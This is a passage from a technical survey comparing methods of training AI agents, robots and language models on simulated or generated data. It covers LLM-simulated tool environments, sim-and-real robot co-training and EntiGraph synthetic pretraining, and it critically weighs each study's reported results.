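Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for agents trained only in the simulator. Errors in the predicted states weaken it by up to 4γre/(1 − γ)², where e is now the largest error for any state and action. In the bound for short branches, k replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the continuations stop after k steps. With γ = 0.95 and perfectly predicted rewards, the DreamGym penalty stays below a tenth of the highest possible return only if e is below about 0.0013. Chen and colleagues expect small errors even with little data, but the largest error over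 every possible state is very hard to check.

### Writing whole runs from a seed

A general-purpose language model can also simulate an environment without being trained on it. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) give GPT-5 or o4-mini one seed run and a description of the available tools. The model writes a complete new run, including the user's requests, the agent's decisions and the tools' replies. Programs check the format and confirm that the tools exist, but nothing checks whether the replies are right. With this method, called Simia, Li and colleagues expanded 76 runs of office tasks into 30,000, 668 runs of computer and web tasks into 15,000, and about 5,000 airline and retail runs into 90,000.

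Unlike most work of this kind, theirs has a baseline trained on the seeds alone. The figures are average scores, and AgentBench here means the computer and web tasks:

| Agent and benchmark | Before training | Seeds alone | Generated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, OfficeBench | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentBench | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 |
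| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AgentBench | 31.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 |

The agent trained on generated runs scored higher every time, but the comparison was not quite fair to the baseline. Both agents made two passes through their data, but for the office tasks the baseline had 152 examples and the other agent had 60,000. The generated runs also contain decisions by GPT-5 or o4-mini, and o4-mini scores 78.6 on OfficeBench by itself, so part of the gain probably comes from copying a much better agent.

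Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of seeds and generated runs. The two did about equally well on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and the generated runs did better on τ²-Bench. The OfficeBench result is the most informative because o4-mini produced both sets there, using the benchmark's actual tools for the seeds. It suggests that invented tool replies did little harm.

They also used o4-mini to simulate the tools while an agent practised, and to decide at the end whether the agent had succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B, already trained on generated runs, solved 57.8% of office tasks involving two applications. This rose to 64.7% after further practice with o4-mini, or to 60.8% when the further practice took place in the actual benchmark instead. For tasks involving three applications, the score rose from 27.3% to 34.5% with o4-mini, or to 28.6% in the benchmark.

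Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simulator's error messages. The benchmark returns a fixed notice of failure, whereas the simulator, o4-mini, gave explanations, such as that a meeting clashed with a lunch break. An agent can evidently learn more from an unrealistic environment than from the original if the extra help leads it to habits that still work without that help. On τ²-Bench, however, practice with o4-mini added only 1.7 to 2.7 points.

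In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, a rival group (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training Qwen3-8B with Simia's reinforcement learning method improved it on one kind of task but made it worse on others. Its score on τ²-Bench rose from 24% to 38% on airline tasks, but fell from 43% to 35% on retail and from 16% to 4% on telecom. On the multi-turn part of BFCL V4, a general test of tool use, it fell from 40% to 2%. Some of that last drop may have come from the model no longer following the required output format, and a rival group may not have gotten the best results the method can produce. Still, an engineer who tested only airline tasks would have missed all of these declines.

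Their own method, TRUSTEE, uses a single 8-billion-parameter model as the agent, the whole environment and the judge. It starts from tool descriptions rather than recorded episodes and gradually makes the tasks harder. It raised Qwen3-8B's multi-turn BFCL score from 39.9% to 46.4% and its scores on the three τ²-Bench domains by about 2 to 3 points each. So a simulator can help an agent without being a stronger model. Tang and colleagues argue that the simulator helps because it has information hidden from the agent, such as the user's goal and the tools the task requires.

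But the result was fragile. When they gave the agent the largest number of tools from the start, the BFCL score fell to 27.4%, well below the untrained model's. They also tested the judge on 410 runs whose correctness they mostly knew in advance, and 28% of the runs it approved were wrong.

### How much a better simulator helps

The Qwen Team trained its simulator on more than 10 million recorded runs from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and web search. To test it on something new, the team chose OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for jobs such as sorting email and managing files. They reduced a small pool of real OpenClaw runs to seeds, each with a starting state and a user's request. They then generated 4,000 environments from these seeds by changing the files and accounts, rewording the requests and combining goals. For each task, a model listed the conditions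 that the finished work had to meet, and these conditions determined the reward.

An agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then practised with one of two simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld or the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus. Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench are benchmarks of similar tasks:

| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Practice with Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
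| Practice with Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

No agent was trained on the seed runs alone or in OpenClaw itself, so these gains don't measure transfer as this report defines it. The comparison between the simulators is more informative. The Qwen Team also used a language model to judge how closely each simulator's predictions matched 2,170 recorded responses. Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8. Training in the moderately more accurate simulator thus gave a useful gain, while training in the other gave almost none. This is at best suggestive evidence that accuracy matters, because there were only two simulators and one may also have produced more instructive tasks for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

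The text an agent sees leaves out much of its environment. If the simulator isn't given the number of customers called Maria Lopez, it has to make one up, and it may make up a different one later. The Qwen Team encountered this problem with agents that use business software. Ordinary simulated practice changed the score from 32.4 to 31.5 on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and from 21.5 to 24.6 on the MCPMark benchmark.

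They then gave the simulator instructions based on real runs that described the database's contents, the permissions, and when to return an error or an incomplete answer. The scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8. The instructions both supplied missing facts and added deliberate difficulties, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

An agent may also benefit from being trained as a world model, without rehearsing in one. In another experiment, the Qwen Team started from a weaker model and trained it only to predict how environments would respond. Its Claw-Eval score rose from 53.6 to 64.9, and its QwenClawBench score rose from 39.8 to 49.4. The agent had learned to anticipate the result of an action before taking it, and the accuracy of its explicit predictions during terminal tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

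### Environments written as code

A program can keep track of two customers with the same name far more reliably than a language model can. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write the environment as Python code rather than to simulate it directly. The code stores the records and carries out each tool call, so if the agent pays the wrong Maria Lopez in its third action, the records still show that payment after its twentieth. The language model also writes functions that check the final records, and the reward is the share of checks passed. These checks may be wrong, but they accept any sequence of actions that leaves the records in the right state.

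One language model tested each environment with 100 tool calls while another inspected the code and the results. Song and colleagues discarded environments that behaved correctly on fewer than 85% of calls. They kept 191 environments, with about 19 tools each, and wrote around 7,000 scenarios for them. Each environment cost about $1 to make, and each scenario about 6 cents.

Qwen3-8B was trained first to imitate a larger model's runs in these environments and then by reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on the multi-turn part of BFCL's previous version, from 38.2 to 44.8 on τ-Bench and from 60.0 to 72.5 on ACEBench-Agent. Reinforcement learning without the larger model's runs gave smaller gains, to 37.6, 42.3 and 63.1. In Tang and colleagues' tests, training with EnvScaler lowered the telecom score from 15.8% to 8.8%, though it caused no collapse like Simia's. The training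 took 170 hours, compared with 30 for TRUSTEE.

EnvScaler doesn't start from recorded episodes, and its success seems to depend little on how similar its environments are to the test's. Song and colleagues trained one agent on the half of the environments most similar to BFCL's and another on the least similar half, and the two did almost equally well. Both agents probably learned a general skill at using tools, which transferred to the test. That skill would help the shop's agent notice two search results, but it would not teach the agent the shop's refund policy.

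Environments written in code also cover fewer situations than a language model can improvise. EnvScaler has no open web search, images, network delays or typical system failures, and its business rules are a language model's guesses. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, builds 1,978 executable environments and replaces some of the guesswork with data collected from the web. Its quality check is rather lenient, though, since a tool needs to pass only a little more than half of the tests that its own generator wrote.

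### Practice against a live search engine

One experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* comes closer to live use, because its baseline agent trained with a real search engine. Another copy of the agent trained in 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 invented rows. This copy couldn't answer from memory because the facts didn't exist anywhere else. Both agents then took WideSearch, a test of 200 research questions whose answers they had to collect from the web and arrange in a table. The questions are curated, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would serve its own users.

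Before training, the agent scored 34.0 on individual table cells. Within the first 60 training steps, it reached 50.3 with the fictional worlds and 45.6 with the live search engine. The Qwen Team had told the simulator to leave complete answers out of its search summaries, so the agent had to open the pages. The agent trained in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per question to 4, while the one trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5, because real summaries often contain the answer. The first agent learned to search more thoroughly because the simulator did not behave like a real search engine. This helped on questions that require a complete table, but for a quick factual question it would mostly add delay and cost.

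## Rebuilding real scenes in simulation to train robots

A physics simulator is more consistent than a language model that simulates an environment. Given the shape, weight and position of every object, it computes what happens when a gripper closes. But someone has to supply those measurements, and an incorrect friction value will skew every run in the same way.

Most of the robots in this section learn by imitation. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control, and a policy learns to produce the recorded movements from the camera images. Each demonstration takes a person's time, so a project may have only 20 to 100 per task. Transfer is easier to measure for these robots than for software agents because researchers can test the trained policy on a physical robot.

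### Moving a recorded grasp

MimicGen (Mandlekar et al., 2023) relies on the fact that a hand picks up a mug in much the same way wherever the mug stands. It cuts a demonstration into segments, each tied to one object. Putting a mug on a saucer, for example, gives one segment tied to the mug and one tied to the saucer. MimicGen then moves the objects in a simulator and moves each segment along with its object.

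Suppose the mug stood 40 cm from the left edge of the counter and 30 cm from the front, at (40, 30), with its handle pointing right. The gripper started at (56, 30) and closed on the handle at (46, 30). In the variant, the mug stands at (20, 50) and has made a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so the handle points towards the back. If o and o′ are the mug's old and new positions and R is its rotation, each recorded gripper position p becomes

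p′ = o′ + R(p − o).

The recorded grasp was 6 cm to the right of the mug's centre. After the quarter-turn, that offset points towards the back, so the new grasp is at (20, 50) + (0, 6) = (20, 56). The approach now starts at (20, 66). The gripper turns through the same angle as the mug and keeps its height. If the saucer hasn't moved, the program copies the second segment unchanged and adds a short movement to join the two segments.

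The geometry doesn't guarantee that the new motion works. The arm may be too short to reach behind the mug, or its elbow may hit a bottle. The program therefore runs the motion in the simulator and keeps it only if the mug ends up on the saucer. This check catches impossible movements but not errors in the simulator's physics.

Keeping only successful attempts can also distort how often each situation appears in the training data. If 90% of attempts succeed in the middle of the counter and 30% near the edge, the same number of attempts in each area yields three times as many examples from the middle. The robot then gets the least practice where the task is hardest, unless the engineer keeps generating attempts until each area has its quota of examples.

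The method multiplies demonstrations with little effort. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a two-handed version of it to turn 10 demonstrations of each humanoid task into 1,000, but all 1,000 reuse grasps from the original 10.

### Learning how to edit one demonstration

With MimicGen, an engineer decides how to divide the task and which object each segment follows. Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OneDemo*, automate more of this, starting from a single successful demonstration. A language model lists the stages of the task and the object that each one concerns. A policy then chooses how long each stage lasts and how to correct its movement:

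new pose = A · ΔT · A⁻¹ · B · (recorded pose).

A is the object's current pose, meaning its position and orientation. B shifts the recorded movement by the distance the object has moved, without turning the movement. ΔT is the learned correction, expressed relative to the object. For the mug, B alone would close the gripper at (26, 50), where there is no longer a handle. If ΔT is a quarter-turn around the mug, the gripper closes at (20, 56), as before.

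The policy learns by trial and error and is rewarded only for completing the task. This is manageable because each attempt involves a handful of these choices instead of hundreds of separate movements.

On 15 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 67.3% of the time when it shifted the demonstration without having learned when to change stages. Learning when to change stages accounted for most of the improvement, raising the success rate to 89.7%. Learning the corrections as well raised it to 92.7%.

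Qian and colleagues also used the system to generate training data for nine harder two-handed tasks. Policies trained on this data succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for policies trained on the same amount of data from the two-handed version of MimicGen. Both training and testing took place in simulation, so these figures measure how well the method covers new object positions, not how well the policies would work on a real robot. The method also assumes that the objects keep their shape.

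### Building the scene from a video

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from one video of a tabletop. The system picks out an object, fills in the image behind it, and repeats until no objects are left. Other models turn each cut-out into a three-dimensional shape and use estimated depth to place it in the scene. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, estimates each object's mass and friction. Finally, a physics engine separates any objects that overlap. The process takes about five minutes per object.

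The system then generates variants of the scene, which Ranawaka and colleagues call digital cousins. It can replace a mug with one with a different handle, move the mug from beside the plate onto it, or propose a new task with the same objects. An operator demonstrates the task 10 to 15 times, and MimicGen generates more demonstrations from these.

The real starting data in this case is the video of the scene, because the operator performs the demonstrations in the simulator. Maddukuri and colleagues also generated more demonstrations from simulated ones. It is less common to transfer a person's movements from the physical robot to the simulator, and the conveyor-belt experiment below tests whether this helps.

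### Varying what nobody measured

Engineers use *domain randomisation* when they don't know the exact value of a quantity such as friction. They draw a new value from a range for each practice attempt instead of giving the simulator a single guess. They can vary lighting, colours and camera positions in the same way.

Suppose a robot has to move a block 20 cm along a table. A block that leaves the gripper at speed v slides v²/(2μg) before stopping, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator always uses μ = 0.3, the policy can learn to give one shove at 1.08 metres per second. On a real table, that shove moves the block only 15 cm if μ = 0.4, and 30 cm if μ = 0.2. If practice covers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.4, no single shove works reliably. The policy does better by keeping the gripper against the block and tracking its position until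 it has moved 20 cm, which also works on a real table whose friction nobody has measured.

Randomisation helps here because the policy can use a better strategy than a single shove. With only one shove allowed, it would have to settle on a compromise speed that was wrong for most tables, so a wider range is not always better. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* that the more widely they randomised colours in the simulated data, the more weight the other data needed in the best mixture.

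### Results on physical robots

Ranawaka and colleagues compared training on real data, simulated data and both. They started from π₀ and π₀.₅, two robot policies already trained on large collections of other demonstrations. For training on real data alone, they used 50 demonstrations per task. They tested the resulting policies on a single physical arm, usually with 25 trials per task.

| Task and starting policy | Simulated only | Real only | Both |
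|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes, π₀ | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack dishes, π₀.₅ | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a drawer, π₀ | 4% | 48% | 80% |
| Put a marker in a drawer, π₀.₅ | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| Throw a cup away, π₀ | 0% | 20% | 76% |
| Throw a cup away, π₀.₅ | 20% | 48% | 96% |

On the two harder tasks, simulated practice was almost useless on its own but very useful when combined with real demonstrations. The robot presumably learned to handle many object positions from the simulation, and learned how the actual drawer and bin behave from the real demonstrations. Testing only the policy trained in simulation would have led an engineer to discard useful training data.

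Varying the objects also helped. A two-armed robot trained on a bin task with only the reconstructed objects scored 97% in simulation and 0% in reality. When three other versions of the objects were added, with the total still at 1,000 demonstrations, it scored 98% in simulation and 45% in reality. With nine versions, the real score was 28%. Plain success rates over the stated 25 trials would be multiples of 4%, so some of these scores probably include partial credit or pooled runs. The change from 0% is still hard to dismiss. Across both robots and three tasks on each, adding nine versions of the objects raised the real scores by about 15 points on average.

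The evidence for improvement in new layouts is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Adding scene variants raised success at putting the marker away in unfamiliar layouts from 0% to 16%, but the detailed results list this test as a simulation. The abstract reports average real-world gains of 21 points from scene variants and 40 from task variants, but both averages exactly match the simulated results.

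Practice on 13 generated tasks raised a multi-task policy's success rate on those tasks from 28% to about 45% on the physical robot. On seven tasks it had not practised, the success rate stayed at 26% or rose to 29%, depending on the starting policy.

SimFoundry can also serve as a test environment, but only for policies that were not trained in it. Its scores for such policies correlated well with real ones (0.91 on average over seven tasks), although three of those correlations rest on only three policies each, and the simulated success rates were sometimes far too low. The policy that scored 97% in simulation and 0% on the robot was trained and tested in the same simulator, which the first part of this report warned against.

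### The conveyor-belt experiment

Simulated practice can fail because of the simulated world or because of how the simulated robot moves. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, using a robot hand that picks objects off a moving belt and sorts them by colour. They had 100 real demonstrations and made four sets of about 1,500 simulated ones, one for each combination of an accurate or rough world with human or machine-planned movements.

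For the accurate world, they calibrated the cameras, measured the positions of the robot and belt, and fitted the simulated motors to recordings of the real ones. For the rough world, they used a tape measure, nominal specifications and a supplied layout, which put the belt 14 mm too low and about 3 cm out of place horizontally. They generated human-like movements by adapting the real demonstrations with MimicGen, and the other movements with a program that proposed grasps and planned a direct path without using any person's movements. In all four sets, they kept only attempts that put the object in the right bin.

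For each set, they then trained a policy on that set and the real demonstrations, and tested it 50 times on the robot. Of these trials, 24 used ordinary conditions, and the other 26 had red lighting, a faster belt, new objects or all three. None of these changes appeared in the real demonstrations.

| Added to 100 real demonstrations | Ordinary conditions (of 24) | New conditions (of 26) | Total |
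|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 10 | 52% |
| Rough world, planned movements | 18 | 11 | 58% |
| Rough world, human-like movements | 20 | 14 | 68% |
| Accurate world, planned movements | 21 | 17 | 76% |
| Accurate world, human-like movements | 23 | 20 | 86% |

Averaged over the other factor, the accurate world added 18 points and human-like movements added 10. Many of the individual confidence intervals overlap, and Liu and colleagues advise reading the differences as trends. A rough calculation from their pooled counts reduces the uncertainty somewhat, putting the benefit of the accurate world between 6 and 30 points and that of human-like movements between −2 and 22. The first effect is therefore probably real, but the second could be chance. Neither range accounts for variation between training runs.

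The comparison between 52% and 86% is more reliable, and the gain wasn't limited to new conditions. But those conditions were missing only from the real demonstrations, since the simulated ones included them. Half of the trials therefore tested whether simulation could fill gaps that the engineers already knew about. The rough simulation with planned movements didn't fill the gap for red lighting. The policy trained with it failed all eight trials, while the policy trained without simulated data succeeded in two of eight.

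Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy imitates people in situations the real demonstrations cover, and uses movements learned in simulation elsewhere. In one run, the hand approached the object as a person would, missed it, then sped back along the belt and caught it. The real data contained few such recoveries because the operators had discarded their failed attempts. The fast, direct movement looked like the planner's. An accurate simulation makes such movements more likely to work in reality, and human-like practice in simulation should make it easier for the policy to return to familiar behaviour afterwards. In another run, a policy trained on only ten real demonstrations and planner-generated movements in a rough simulation picked up the object with the planner's usual two-finger pinch and never released it.

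If this explanation is right, human-like movement should matter less as the simulated world becomes more accurate. The main experiment doesn't show this, since human-like movement added five successes in both the rough world and the accurate one. In a smaller follow-up, Liu and colleagues made the simulated video look more realistic and trained on 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations. Human-like and planned movements each gave 17 successes in 24 trials. This fits the explanation, but a test of that size could easily miss a 10-point difference.

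They also compared simulated practice with simply collecting more real data, using a larger policy that their company had already trained on other tasks:

| Training data for the pretrained policy | Ordinary conditions (of 24) | New conditions (of 26) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 14 | 14 | 56% |
| 100 real and 1,500 rough, planned | 22 | 18 | 80% |
| 100 real and 1,500 accurate, human-like | 24 | 21 | 90% |
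| 1,000 real | 24 | 17 | 82% |

On this test, the 1,500 accurate simulated demonstrations were worth at least 900 real ones, or 0.6 each. That figure is unusually high and depends heavily on the choice of test. Both policies got every ordinary trial right, so those trials can't show which is better. In the new conditions, only the policy trained on simulated demonstrations had practised with the lighting, speeds and objects of the test. A few dozen real demonstrations under red light and on a fast belt might have closed the gap, but Liu and colleagues didn't try that.

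### Whether the simulation has to resemble the scene

Some of the benefit may come from practising with any simulated robot at all. Maddukuri and colleagues tested this with a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid at a table. They had 50 real demonstrations of each arm task and 20 of each humanoid task. They added either simulated versions of the actual tasks or a large general collection that someone could have made without knowing them. For the humanoid, none of the ten tasks in the general collection matched a real one. These are average success rates on the physical robots, over three tasks each:

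| Training data | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 31% | 60% |
| Real and general simulation | 70% | 77% |
| Real and matched simulation | 80% | 83% |
| All three | 81% | 85% |

Most of the improvement came with general simulation, though one task, closing a cupboard door, skews the arm's average because it went from 10% to 100% with either kind of simulation. Matching the simulation to the real scene added another 7 to 10 points. For the humanoid, it did so with 1,000 simulated demonstrations instead of 10,000, so nearby practice was much more efficient. To show that variants have to be of the same scene, a study needs to compare them with unrelated simulation as well as with real-only training.

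Maddukuri and colleagues also tested the policies on cases missing from the real data. They removed every real demonstration with the object in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with the object there. Matched simulation, which still included the middle, raised the arm's success rate from 11% to 28% and the humanoid's from 43% to 100%. With unfamiliar objects, it raised the arm's rate from 33% to 50% and the humanoid's from 10% to 80%. The size of the benefit evidently depends a lot on the robot and the task.

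### Wrong looks and wrong physics

Perfecting every part of a simulator takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which errors do the most damage. Wei and colleagues studied this with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position. They couldn't remove the differences between simulation and reality at will, so they used a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real world and changed the original simulator step by step.

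Their basic simulator assumed that the block stops moving as soon as the pusher does. Replacing this assumption with the target's physics raised success by 15.5 points. Changing the average colours did little harm. For pushing tasks, they recommend working on physics before appearance, and they note that tasks where the robot grips the object firmly might be less sensitive to physics.

Other results suggest that visual accuracy can matter too, sometimes more than physics. When Maddukuri and colleagues left the simulated camera in its default position instead of roughly matching the real one, success fell from 67% to 56% for the arm and from 95% to 70% for the humanoid. Liu and colleagues cite a study of policies transferred directly from simulation in which realistic rendering mattered more than the details of contact. Their own experiment can't separate the effects of visual and physical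 accuracy, because the accurate world improved the cameras and the motors together.

Part of the disagreement may come from calling very different errors "visual". A simulated mug with the wrong colour still appears in the right part of the picture, but if the camera is in the wrong place, the policy learns to reach for the wrong spot. That is as much a geometric error as measuring the table incorrectly.

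Wei and colleagues also found that perfect visual realism can hurt performance. When they made the two simulators look identical but left their physics different, success fell slightly, because the same image required different pushes in each simulator and the policy had no input identifying which one it was in. Adding a label for the simulator restored the lost performance. When the physics also matched, making the images identical helped.

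Policies trained on both real and simulated data learned to tell them apart. A simple classifier could identify the source every time from a policy's internal encoding of its observations. This changes the effect of simulator errors. Unlike the single estimate in the waiting-time example, a policy that can tell real from simulated input can rely on real demonstrations in the real world when it has them, and use simulated ones only for what is missing.

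To check this, Wei and colleagues compared a policy's movements with the most similar examples in its training data. On the real robot, most of the nearest examples were real, although the training set contained ten times as many simulated ones. Liu and colleagues tried a similar comparison on the conveyor task and found it unreliable, because it sometimes classed movements as simulated when the policy had not been trained on any simulated data. The idea that policies switch between sources is plausible, but neither group has shown directly which source a particular movement came from.

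### Sharing without confusing the two worlds

A policy that completely separates simulation from reality could not apply what it learns in simulation to the real world. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* that a policy has to represent similar situations in simulation and reality similarly, while still keeping track of which one it is in. They examined diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement.

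In their analysis, each refinement step averages over the training examples, giving more weight to those whose situation and movement resemble the current ones. If the policy represents real and simulated mugs completely differently, the simulated examples get almost no weight. If it represents them identically, real and simulated examples both get weight, and the policy may choose a movement that suits simulation but not reality. Co-training works best when the representations fall between these extremes.

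The experimental results mostly agree. Across several settings, policies with more similar representations of the two worlds tended to succeed more often. In a simulated test, training the policy to make the representations less similar lowered average success from 52% to 47%. But when the two worlds looked alike and differed only in physics, policies with more similar representations could perform worse, much as Wei and colleagues had found.

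The two groups disagree about how useful it is to give the policy a label saying which world it is in. In Wei and colleagues' simulated tests, adding the label improved on ordinary co-training. Lei and colleagues' physical robot averaged 15.3 successes in 30 trials with or without the label alone. They got 21 in 30 by combining the label with training that made the rest of the representation more alike across the two worlds, and by blending in some of the prediction the policy makes without the label.

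That result is less impressive than it looks, because it averages only the best of three proportions of real data for each task, chosen using the test results themselves. Over all nine runs, ordinary co-training succeeded in 39% of trials and the combined method in 54%, while real data alone gave 28%. The paper's text reports about 74% for the combined method, but its table gives 70% even with the best proportions.

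### How much real data to mix in

The proportion of real to simulated data matters in the robot experiments, as it did in the earlier error formulas, but the best proportion varied between experiments. In Maddukuri and colleagues' test with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, the best mixture was 1% real. If the demonstrations were of similar length, each simulated one counted about twice as much as a real one. Cutting the real share to 0.5% or 0.1% lowered the success rate from 95% to as low as 60%.

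Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger real share often worked well. Of the four co-trained policies whose internal encodings they examined, three had trained on 75% real data and one on 0.5%. Lei and colleagues had 50 real demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones per task. These are their results for ordinary co-training on the robot, as successes in 30 trials:

| Task | Real only | 1.6% real | 10% real | 30% real |
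|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 11 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| Putting a mug away | 8 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Hanging up a mug | 6 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

The best mix of real and simulated data differs between tasks, and two of the nine mixtures did no better than real data alone. But with 30 trials, a difference of four or five successes could easily be luck, so some of this pattern is probably noise. Anyone choosing a mix for a new task has the same problem, because each candidate needs its own training run and its own set of robot trials.

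Wei and colleagues' results also show how the benefit changes with the amount of real data. They tested each policy in 20 real trials:

| Real demonstrations | Real only | Best with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | slightly fewer than 20 |

Ten real demonstrations plus simulated data gave better results than 50 real demonstrations alone, so the simulated data helped at least as much as 40 more real demonstrations would have. Once there was enough real data to do well without simulation, adding simulated data did not improve results on this test.

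They also estimated the trade-off between their two simulators, where they could measure it more precisely. The error on held-out demonstrations was proportional to S^(−0.332) · T^(−0.397), where S is the number of demonstrations from the basic simulator and T the number from the target one. With S = 2,000 and T = 50, one more target demonstration reduces this error as much as 48 more basic ones, and reduces the error in the final movements as much as 82 more. These rates are for the next demonstration in one pushing task, but they suggest a much lower value for simulated demonstrations than the 0.6 from the conveyor belt. Success rates also levelled off as simulated data grew, but at a higher level when there was more target data.

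Wei and colleagues found that training on simulation first and then on real demonstrations did worse than mixing the two throughout, both on the robot and between simulators. Adding a final stage of real data after mixing didn't consistently help either. These results conflict with the simplest reading of Li and Zou's theory, in which putting real data last removes the simulator's lasting bias. Li and Zou's model produces the same output for both data sources, whereas Wei and colleagues' policies can respond differently to each and so have less bias to remove. With only 10 or 50 real demonstrations, a final stage on real data alone also makes the policy more likely to memorise them.

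## Writing variants of a document or a problem for a language model

A robot that memorises ten demonstrations has learned too little, because the mug in them will be somewhere else tomorrow. With text, the content of the seed document or problem is sometimes all the model needs to learn. A shop may want its agent to know a four-page returns policy, and a mathematician may want a proof of one particular theorem. The deployment distribution is then very narrow, consisting only of questions about that policy or that single theorem.

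The agent can therefore train on the policy without limit, but the shop must keep its test questions out of training. The real-only baseline is the same model trained on the policy itself, or on attempts at the theorem itself, with no generated text.

### Why rereading a document teaches so little

A language model learns from text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Suppose the policy contains the sentence "Returned gifts earn store credit." A model that reads it fifty times becomes very good at completing "Returned gifts earn". It may still fail when a customer asks what earns store credit, because the question gives the end of the sentence and asks for the beginning. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

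Models learn public facts well, but they see each one in hundreds or thousands of forms, as Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. Linear algebra appears in textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and working code, while the shop's policy appears once.

Yang and colleagues measured the problem on 265 articles and short books, about 5,000 tokens each and 1.3 million in total. The collection comes with 4,609 four-choice questions. They added the title and author to each question so that a model could tell which text it was about, then asked for answers without showing the text. Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 39.5% before any extra training. Guessing would give 25%, so the model could already work out some answers from the wording or from general knowledge.

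Further training on the 265 texts made the score worse. The researchers had tuned both the number of passes and the amount of ordinary pretraining text mixed in, so the baseline was fair. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection may damage the model's general command of English, and that each fact appears in too few forms for the model to learn it in a usable way.

### Writing about every pair

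EntiGraph has two steps. A language model first reads a document and lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in it. The model then receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes about how they are related in that document. Each answer becomes a new training text.

In the returns policy, one page might state that returned gifts earn store credit, and another that store credit expires after twelve months. A text about gifts and expiry would state that a customer who returns a gift has a year to spend the credit. The policy implies this without stating it, and a model trained only on the policy might not connect the two sentences.

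The lists also force variety. A policy with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which makes 1,330 different writing assignments. Asking a model 1,330 times to rewrite the policy would mostly produce the same points in new words.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, 350 for every token in the originals. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two passes over this text, again with ordinary text mixed in. In the table, "with the text" means the Llama models received passages found by a search system, while the GPT models received the entire correct document.

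| Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Some of the gain could come from copying the general skill of the much stronger model that wrote the training material. But the small model scored higher than GPT-4 itself did without access to the text, which is hard to explain unless the small model learned a good deal from the documents.

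Paraphrasing is the more demanding comparison, because it also turns the originals into a larger body of generated text. Yang and colleagues used three rewriting prompts repeatedly, and the scores rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph. They stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, when the difference was already clear, so the comparison covers less than a tenth of EntiGraph's full range.

With EntiGraph, accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling added about the same number of points, so the last 227 million tokens raised accuracy about as much as a single million had early on.

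The benefit extended beyond multiple-choice questions to summaries. After some training in following instructions, the models summarized articles from only the title and author's name, and GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the article. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts mainly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the article's important points and only a few more errors. The EntiGraph model could also compare what one critic had written in two articles, although no generated text had covered both.

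The shop, however, could simply put its four-page policy in the prompt. In the table, Llama with a search system but no EntiGraph training beat the EntiGraph model without search. Adding EntiGraph training to search gained another 2.2 points. The search had already found the right article for 99.6% of questions, so the training must have helped in some other way, perhaps by supplying context that the retrieved passages left out.

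### How far rearranging facts can go

If the generator is accurate, its texts contain only facts that the documents state or imply. Yang and colleagues describe EntiGraph as rearranging knowledge and analyse it with a simple network model. In this model, the documents state each possible relation between two of V entities with probability λ/V, so each entity has about λ stated relations. The learner remembers every relation it reads and deduces nothing. At each step, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations from the first to the second. If it finds one, it writes down how the first is related to every entity along the chain.

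With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the documents state about 2,000 relations out of 999,000 possible ones, or 0.2%. The generator can eventually write down every pair that a chain connects. In a large network their share approaches

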